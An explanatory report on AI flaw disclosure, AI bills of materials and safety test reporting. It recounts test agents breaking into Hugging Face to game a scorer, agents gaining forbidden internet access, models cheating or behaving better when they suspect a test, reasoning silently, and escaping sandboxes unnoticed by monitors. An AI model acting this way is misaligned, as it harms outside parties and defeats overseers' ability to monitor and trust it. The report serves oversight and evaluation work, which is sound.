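The researchers want a standard flaw report that identifies the system and its version, describes the behaviour and the policy it breaches, and estimates how often the flaw occurs and whom it affects. The frequency estimate would help employees confirm the flaw, because someone who knows that an email triggers it once in 200 attempts will not give up after 20.

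The second proposal is that companies open broad disclosure programmes and protect good-faith researchers legally. Besides suing a researcher, an AI company can close the account they need to study its model. Someone testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to send the kind of request that gets accounts closed. Companies can fairly object that an attacker would also claim to be doing research. Published rules, such as stopping once a flaw is clear and not using other people's data, make it easier to tell researchers from attackers, but some cases will still need judgement.

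Finally, they propose a centre that would pass reports to every developer, deployer and other party that a flaw may affect. The agencies' guide warns about leaks, and that warning applies strongly here. If a jailbreak, a wording that defeats a model's safeguards, works on ten companies' models and none has a fix, telling all ten greatly increases the number of people who could reveal it, but telling only one leaves the other nine unaware that their customers are exposed. A centre could reduce the risk of leaks by first sending only a description of the flaw and a test result, and releasing the jailbreak's exact wording to a few named people.

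### What companies have adopted

Companies have mostly taken up the second proposal, by extending bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden questions, against its safeguards on weapons. That July OpenAI offered the same amount for a jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology. Participants applied for a place and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The agencies' guide advises against blanket agreements of this kind, but that advice was meant for vulnerabilities that a maker can patch. Secrecy is easier to justify for a jailbreak that still works, provided the company reports how many jailbreaks it received and what it did about them.

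Google launched a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks and problems with its models' output, which it asked people to report inside the product. Google argued that such problems need long-term work on trends across many reports, and that bounties for single findings do not suit this work. That is a reasonable argument against paying for these reports, but a weaker one for making careful researchers use the same reporting channel as ordinary users, with no promise of a reply.

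Legal protection has advanced too. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But deployers such as the shop and most researchers do not belong to the Forum, so it only partly meets the need for a coordinating centre. Harmful content is another gap, since the disclosure policies of the 264 vendors in the earlier study tended to cover technical vulnerabilities.

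### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of security problems, and had turned off many of the safeguards it applies to public products. The public learned about the incident in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What the public learned |
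|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Nobody knew which model it used. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype, now shut down. The agents had also used accounts on four other services. |
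| 29 July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical account of the intrusion |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff, at a security conference | The agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and two outside research groups | OpenAI's 37-page report and a separate 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave customers practical advice within days, recommending that they replace their access tokens. The company also reported that it had found no sign of tampering with public models and had informed law enforcement. It added that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff used an open model on their own machines.

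OpenAI's first account, published on 21 July, was less complete than the August report. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also disclosed that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize the message board's significance,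 and the tests resumed.

In July OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. The outside analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found instead that the agents could already produce the answers. They had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have stopped them. In August OpenAI gave the same motive and added that its own version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to evade.

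METR and Redwood could make this correction because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs in May fall outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of why it missed them. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and that its report contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's.

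The repairs again differed between software and models. OpenAI told another company about the vulnerabilities its agents had exploited in that company's software, and Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its own code. OpenAI had no comparable fix for the research model, so it shut the model down, encrypted it and restricted access. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after studying the breach closely, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

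### The October practices for agent incidents

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It follows from the government's AI Action Plan, which had asked NIST to help build AI into existing incident response, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST explained in a May presentation. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test models.

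The agencies use "super intelligence agents" for what most people call AI agents. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. In a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. A control incident need not harm an outsider. By this definition, the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, six weeks before they reached Hugging Face, looks like a control incident or at least a near-miss.

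The definition excludes actions that an attacker prompted. If the refund assistant pays a dishonest customer because of a hidden instruction in his email, the shop has a security problem, and the ordinary route applies as far as it can. If the assistant starts moving money without being asked, the shop has a control incident. Staff may not know which has happened until they read the logs, so the first hour of the response should be the same for both.

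The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, to agree on severity scores in advance, and to build ways to stop an agent quickly. Before resuming work, a company should verify and strengthen its containment. OpenAI rebuilt the affected software after the July outage, but its agents regained internet access by 8 July, which suggests that this verification has to be demanding.

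The agencies also want companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel would not have helped Hugging Face at first, because it did not know whose agents were attacking it. The reporting practices therefore give more of the responsibility to the operator, who should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are voluntary, so any binding deadline has to come from separate laws.

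METR wants outsiders to have more say in what such reports cover. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It asks companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR and Redwood could see from transcripts what the agents did in one week of July, but they would need this broader access to find out why training produced agents that behave this way.

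## Records of what a model was built from

An advisory only helps people who know they have the affected component. When LiteLLM's maker disclosed in October that version 1.107.0 contained malware, a company whose programmers had installed the library could check which version it had, but one that had bought an assistant containing LiteLLM might never have heard of the library.

### How a software bill of materials works

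A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of everything in a program. It gives each component's name, maker, version, hash and licence, and shows which components contain which others. Suppose the assistant includes a toolkit for building agents that itself includes LiteLLM, and the shop keeps the assistant's SBOM on file. When the advisory appears, a scanning tool searches the file for LiteLLM 1.107.0, finds it two levels down and flags the assistant. Without the SBOM, the shop would have to ask each of its suppliers and wait for answers.

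This works only if the list is complete. Under US guidance from 2021, an SBOM needed to cover only the top level of components, so the assistant's list could have named the toolkit and omitted LiteLLM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, replaces that guidance and recommends listing components at every level. A customer should then be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in an unlisted component does not affect the product. CISA also wants a new SBOM for every release. SBOM authors who leave a required field empty should state whether they do not know the information or are withholding it.

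A product with a match is not always at risk, because it may include a vulnerable library without running the vulnerable part. The maker can publish a separate machine-readable notice, for instance in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format, to tell customers whether the flaw affects the product and whether a fix is coming.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

If the shop runs its own model, an ordinary SBOM for the server would list PyTorch and the other libraries, but not the model the shop started from or the training data, which mostly determine the model's behaviour. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds both. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published its first list of what an AIBOM should contain. The list has 13 elements for each model and ten for each dataset, plus others for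 the whole system, its infrastructure, security controls and performance. It is voluntary, and the French agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The group considered including an element recording how much a system decides on its own, but left it out. Without it, an evaluator would have to work out from the description of data flows whether the shop's assistant can issue refunds or only draft replies.

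The shop adapted the reading model in its redesigned assistant from an open model. The entry below is an invented example of a record for that reading model. A real entry would hold the same information in a machine-readable format.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | refund-reader, version 2.1 |
| Model hash | 9f2c…71e0 |
| Derived from | larkspur-8b-chat, version 1.2, hash 47ab…c903 |
| Training steps | Fine-tuning on labelled examples, three passes |
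| Dataset A | shop-emails-2025, hash d05e…118b. Source: the shop's mailbox, January to December 2025. Contains personal data |
| Dataset B | helptalk-3, hash 6b19…f4a2. Source: 40 public forums (list attached), collected April 2026. Derived from helptalk-2 |
| Licences | Model: Apache 2.0. Dataset A: the shop's own. Dataset B: unknown |
| Evaluations | 200 hostile emails, 12 September 2026, results attached |
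| Author and date of record | The shop, 14 September 2026 |

### Was the base model compromised?

Suppose the publisher of another model, larkspur-8b, announces that attackers replaced the weights of version 1.0 for two weeks in May, and gives the hash of the malicious file. The shop's record does not mention larkspur-8b, because the shop started from larkspur-8b-chat, so the next step is to check the record for larkspur-8b-chat. If that record lists larkspur-8b 1.0 as the parent, with the malicious hash, the shop's model descends from the compromised one. If it lists the genuine file's hash, this attack did not affect the shop.

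The shop cannot identify the parent model by hashing its own, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. This makes the "derived from" field the only link in the record between a model and its parent. The G7 list has two places for this information, one in the model's general description and one as a relationship between components. The second is much more useful, because a scanner can follow a relationship from one record to the next but may misread a paragraph.

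Even if there is a match, the shop's model may not misbehave, because fine-tuning may have weakened any backdoor. But the shop cannot easily test for a backdoor without the trigger, so the safest option is to repeat the fine-tuning from a genuine copy.

### Did the training data include a poisoned source?

Suppose researchers discover that somebody planted hostile documents on a gardening forum in March 2026. The shop checks the list of sources for helptalk-3 and finds the forum. The dataset's publisher collected the posts in April, so they may include the planted documents. If the publisher had collected them in February, the shop could have ruled this dataset out.

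The shop also has to check the data behind larkspur-8b-chat and larkspur-8b, since its own model started from their weights. The records are likely to be less useful here. A developer might truthfully describe the source of its training data as "public web pages", which is too broad to show whether a particular forum was included. The dataset's hash does not help either, because it identifies the whole file and cannot be used to list the pages inside.

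The G7 list's ten dataset elements cover the origin of the data and the method of collection, but not the collection date. A developer could fill in every element and still be unable to tell the shop whether the forum copy dates from before or after March. The UK code is more useful for this purpose because it recommends recording the web address and date of scraped data.

A compromised model can also influence another through training data. If it wrote some of the example replies in helptalk-3, the shop's model may have learned from them even though neither model descends from the other. The G7 list therefore includes how a dataset's creators produced any synthetic data and which models a developer used for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

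| Field | If it is blank |
|---|---|
| Parent model | The search stops, and any earlier models remain unknown |
| Parent model's hash | The shop cannot tell a genuine copy from a malicious one with the same name |
| Dataset's name and identifier | The shop cannot look up the dataset at all |
| Dataset's sources and collection dates | The shop cannot tell whether the forum was included, or whether the copy predates the poisoning |
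| Dataset it derives from | Poisoned text from an older dataset may go unnoticed in a newer one |
| Dataset's hash | The shop cannot tell the original from a cleaned version |

A blank field doesn't mean the answer is no. If the developer marked it withheld, the shop can ask for the information. CISA wants authors to have a procedure for requests about security information they have removed. If the developer marked it unknown, there may be nobody to ask, and the shop has to decide whether to keep a model it cannot clear.

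### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers were documenting models and datasets in prose before anyone proposed AIBOMs. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. A card's nine sections cover topics including the model's intended use, its training and test data, and its results for different groups of people. In 2021 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which a dataset's creators answer a long series of questions, such as who paid for the work, whether people in the data consented, and which tasks the dataset is unsuitable for.

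An evaluator may need these answers to judge whether a dataset suits a product, and a list of components would not contain most of them. However, neither format has a section on security. A model card includes security only among the risks and harms under "ethical considerations", so a developer can complete the card without mentioning how someone might attack the model.

Appel's 2025 proposal, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, would add a tenth section to the model card. Developers would describe what might attract attackers, how they screened the training data, which protections they applied to the model, how they limit attempts to copy it through repeated queries, and the results of security tests. The proposal would also add four questions to datasheets, including whether anyone has successfully attacked the dataset and whether it will receive security updates.

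Appel concedes that such details could help attackers, though the danger varies between the proposed entries. A thief who knows how many queries trigger an alarm can stay below that number, so it belongs in a confidential record. A list of past attacks on a dataset mostly helps its users. Appel also warns that people writing the documentation may lack the information and enter something false, and that the proposal does nothing about developers who write no documentation. An earlier study that Appel cites found that fewer than half of the models examined had a model card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything under risks, limitations and biases.

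### How much of a record developers make available

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, measured how much of an AIBOM a tool could fill in from public information. They started with a snapshot of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, which writes an AIBOM from the model's page and files. They counted the fields the generator filled.

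| Information | Share of 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, which makes the documentation look better than it is. Twenty of those 100 points are for four fields that the generator fills in automatically, such as the format's name and a serial number, and no model scored below 46.6. Average completeness was 19.51 per cent for the fields that depend on model cards.

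The zero for intended use probably makes the documentation look worse than it is. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in every record, and it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 publishers described what their model was for. The generator probably does not extract these fields, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its limitations may affect which fields appear. Other tools have similar problems. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which SBOM generators often produced different lists from the same software.

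The shop could not answer its question about poisoned data for about 61 per cent of the models, because their records name no dataset. It could probably get an answer for well under 39 per cent of them, since the researchers did not report whether the records included sources, dates or hashes. They also did not report whether the records named the base model, so the study does not show how often the shop could answer its first question.

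Among models with a link to a research paper, 64.93 per cent named a dataset, compared with 35.35 per cent of the rest. About 84 per cent of the sample were text-generation models. The study excluded private models and measured only whether information was present, not whether it was true.

### Where SPDX and CycloneDX differ

Most bills of materials use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, and an evaluator can learn much the same from either. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the group that extended SPDX to AI, reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracing provenance and licences, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

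SPDX has separate fields for how the creators of a training dataset collected it, anonymised it and update it. It also separates the licence a publisher declares from the one the record's author concludes is correct, so an evaluator can see when the two differ. If the licence is unclear, a tool can enter "NoAssertion", as the generator AIGen does (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, *AIGen*, 2026).

SPDX 3.0 has no specific way to record who took part in testing a model. An evaluator might find the results but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the tester was independent. SPDX 3.0 also lacks fields for configuration and deployment, which Rajbahadur and colleagues list as proposals for version 3.1.

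CycloneDX is useful for answering "are we affected?" because security teams already build it into their automated checks. Users can also extend it, as Radanliev and colleagues did by adding fields for the model's hash, the sources of its training data and the conditions of access to them. But evaluators may miss such custom fields if their software does not recognise them.

### When the developer's record may be false

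A complete record can still be untrue. A developer that trained on pirated books has a reason to leave them out. Honest developers also make mistakes, and automation does not eliminate them. When Pepe and colleagues tried the automated tool AIGen on eight projects, they rated 91 per cent of the 124 fields perfect or good. The tool copied settings and test scores reliably from training logs, but the prose fields, which a language model wrote, sometimes contained invented details.

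A signature does not prove that a record is true, because a developer can sign a false one. The alternative is to have the training system generate the record. In AIBoMGen, a platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, a developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but cannot run its own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the result.

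Such a record proves that a training run with the recorded files and settings produced the model, so the developer cannot omit a dataset used in that run. However, the hash is useful only to someone who has the dataset, so an evaluator with confidential access could check it but the public could not.

The platform's design also seems to leave a loophole. A developer could train a model elsewhere on data it wants to hide, upload the result as its "starting model", and run a brief training job on harmless data. The record would be accurate but cover only the training on harmless data. An evaluator should therefore ask for an attested record of the starting model too. Vandendriessche and colleagues want to link such records automatically but leave that for future work.

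Creating the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The greater drawback is lost flexibility, because the approved jobs cover only classification and regression with one software library, TensorFlow, and somebody has to vet any new training method before developers can use it. The researchers tested this proof of concept on a machine with a single consumer graphics card.

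Everyone also has to trust the platform's operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces that need by isolating a program and its data in a protected part of the computer's hardware, even if an attacker controls the operating system. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that the hardware can also prove to someone elsewhere which program is running inside. An auditor who has approved a training program can then confirm that the developer is running it unaltered.

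The auditor still has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some Intel TEEs. According to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), existing systems also attest only to how the environment was set up at the start. This does not show that the program then ran as claimed, or that nothing else affected its output. The paper's system, EVOLVE, ties proof that the program ran to measurements of its inputs and outputs. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for a simple kind of neural network.

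*Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes full-scale training of large models inside a TEE as often impractical, because these models need graphics processors and most widely available TEEs are in ordinary processors. It proposes a system that keeps the checking program in the TEE, sends the heavy computation to an untrusted graphics processor and recomputes a random sample of the results. Newer graphics processors have protections of their own, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that using them can still add substantial overhead, particularly for training on large amounts of data.

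A TEE can also attest to the evaluations in an AIBOM. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that could help the operator of a self-driving car prove after an accident that the model in the car had passed an audit. The prototype is slow, and its designers estimate that even a version on suitable graphics processors might take five times as long as an ordinary test. They suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which maker to trust. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also increase the risk of the model being stolen, because a break in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights.

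## What a safety test report must disclose

The shop's bill of materials lists an evaluation of the reading model on 200 hostile emails and includes the results. A perfect score would be more or less reassuring depending on who wrote the emails, how hard they tried to fool the model, and whether a spam filter removed the worst ones first. Large developers publish most of their test results in system cards, which extend model cards to cover the whole product around a model, including its safeguards. Readers can use a system card to judge risk only if it includes such facts about the tests along with the scores.

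### One model, three refusal rates

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In one test, it asked the model to help evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for several variants built on the same underlying model.

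| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Separate biology filters off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Separate biology filters off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

A company could truthfully advertise the last figure, because customers get the production safeguards. But if a jailbreak got past the filters, or a developer turned them off for trusted customers, the only protection left would be the model's own training, and the first variant hardly ever refused. OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the problem, so the 2.1 per cent figure was soon out of date as well.

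Seven facts can change what a score means:

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version tested | An update can improve or undo the result |
| Number of trials | No failures in 20 attempts is much weaker evidence than none in 2,000 |
| Effort spent provoking failure | A model that withstands ten minutes of attack may give way after ten hours |
| Safeguards on or off | The score may describe the model, its filters or both |
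| Overlap between training and test data | The model may have memorised the answers |
| Who ran the test | A developer can choose tests that it expects its model to pass |
| Results left out | The published scores may be the best of many |

The version tested matters even if the developer never releases it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

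A safety test report must disclose how much effort testers needed to get around a system's safeguards, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to a government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so pass-or-fail results alone would show no progress. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

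Even a small test can be informative if the report describes its conditions. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the model sometimes went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, and that the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. From these counts, a reader can calculate a rate of 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent. Because the report discloses that the safeguards were off, the reader can also see that the rate does not describe models such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic releases with them on.

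### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of trials, and the outcome of each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3/n, unless n is very small. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, the testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

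An attacker can try more than once, so even a 1 per cent failure rate can leave a system vulnerable. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could be as high as | Chance of success in 10 tries, up to | Chance of success in 100 tries, up to |
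|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

If no attack succeeds in testing and an attacker gets as many tries as the testers had, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success is 95 per cent, however many tries that is. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the testers need about 58 trials without a successful attack for each attempt the attacker can make.

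The assistant passed all 200 of the shop's test emails, but its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. The shop expects about two hostile emails a day, so at that rate about one a month would succeed. The shop could tolerate this with the redesigned assistant, which has limits on refunds, but not with one that has unlimited access to the refund tool.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the testers' attacks resemble those the model will face. Real attackers break both assumptions. They learn from failed attempts, so their tenth try may be much better than their first. They also share what works, as in the earlier example of a refund wording that spread on a forum overnight. Once someone has found such a wording, the next person to use it has a close to 100 per cent chance of success.

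The calculation can also overstate the danger. Suppose 1 per cent of wordings always fool the model and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 randomly chosen wordings has a 63 per cent chance of success, but one who sends a single randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1 per cent chance.

A safety test report should give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of attempts. If 300 prompts are paraphrases of ten basic attacks, they may provide little more information than ten trials would. With no failures in ten trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 26 per cent.

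### Overlap between training and test data

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can get a high score by memorizing them. Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly, or 60 per cent. If 100 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered only 200 of the other 400 correctly, or 50 per cent. Overlap between training data and test questions can also distort a safety test, because a model that has learned to refuse a well-known list of jailbreaks may still comply with a new one.

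Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues that a model could find by searching. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A tester who checked only the training data would have missed this.

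A report should explain how the testers looked for overlap between the test questions and the model's training data, and give a second score without the suspect questions. A newer version of the test can also help show whether shortcuts raised the score. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra a virology test and an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. The model scored about 61 per cent on each, so shortcuts probably do not explain its score on the older test.

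### Results left out

The virology scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer. SecureBio discloses this and has a good reason for it, since it wanted to measure what the model knows. But a reader who missed the explanation might think ordinary users could get correct answers to 61 per cent of the questions.

In other tests, the refusals can be the harm, so leaving them out hides it. An assistant for job applicants could refuse to help members of one religion more often than other applicants, even if every answer it does give is faultless. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) notes that fairness audits often drop refusals as missing data.

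They also show how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. They tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotyped language about Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate of stereotyped terms exceeded 5 per cent for all four groups when they asked the model to continue a story, but for none when they asked it for a human-resources memo. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could have flagged the model for every group or for none, and either result would have been technically correct. If a developer runs both tests but publishes only the memo score, readers cannot tell from that score that the story test was run.

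### When a model suspects a test

Test results are useful only if models behave in a test roughly as they would in real use. Many recent models recognise tests and might behave better than usual when they do, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the findings very tentative, and models are rarely told so plainly that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its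 good results on obvious traps may not extend to less obvious ones.

Test awareness is one of several trends that worry AISI. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, the institute reports a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning so that it can stop the agent before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the post, add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

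- In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.
- Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

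The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The model therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45 per cent is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16 per cent for judging how often this model escaped unnoticed when told to escape. Neither figure predicts how often a customer's agent would try to escape, because AISI gave the instruction itself and used a pre-release version with safeguards off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

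The mathematics result also affects how to measure test awareness. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can probably also suspect a test without mentioning it, so counting suspicions in its written reasoning may miss many of them. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

A report should state how often the model seemed to suspect a test, and whether the testers looked for signs of this in its writing or internal activity. It should also compare the model's behaviour with and without that suspicion, as peralice did by adding a sentence. Without this comparison, even experts may disagree about what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better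 behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether the improvement came from better training or test awareness.

A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, and developers should not dismiss a failure on those grounds either.

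### Reading the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic measures test awareness in its November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three earlier models.

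| Fact | What it means for the 43 per cent |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The figure is for Mythos 5.2 and may not hold after an update |
| Number of trials | With 100 transcripts per model, a rise from 36 to 43 per cent could easily be chance. With 1,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation |
| Effort | The transcripts come from automated audits, so the share in ordinary use could be very different |
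| Safeguards | Filters around the model matter less here, because the score concerns the model's internal activity |
| Overlap | If the model had read about earlier audits in training, it might recognise a new one more easily |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic did. An outsider would need access to the model's internal activity to repeat it |
| Results left out | cheema found little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour |

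If there were enough transcripts, a reader can infer that test awareness influences this model's choices more often than it influenced its predecessors' choices. That is a reason to put less trust in the good behaviour Anthropic observed in its other tests of the model. The reader cannot infer how much less, because the 43 per cent figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse when it suspected a test.

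The figure also does not show how often the model suspected a test but did not act on the suspicion, because those transcripts score below 6. This may partly explain the gap between Anthropic's 43 per cent and AISI's 96 per cent. AISI counted every run in which the model considered whether it was being tested, and it also used a different test.

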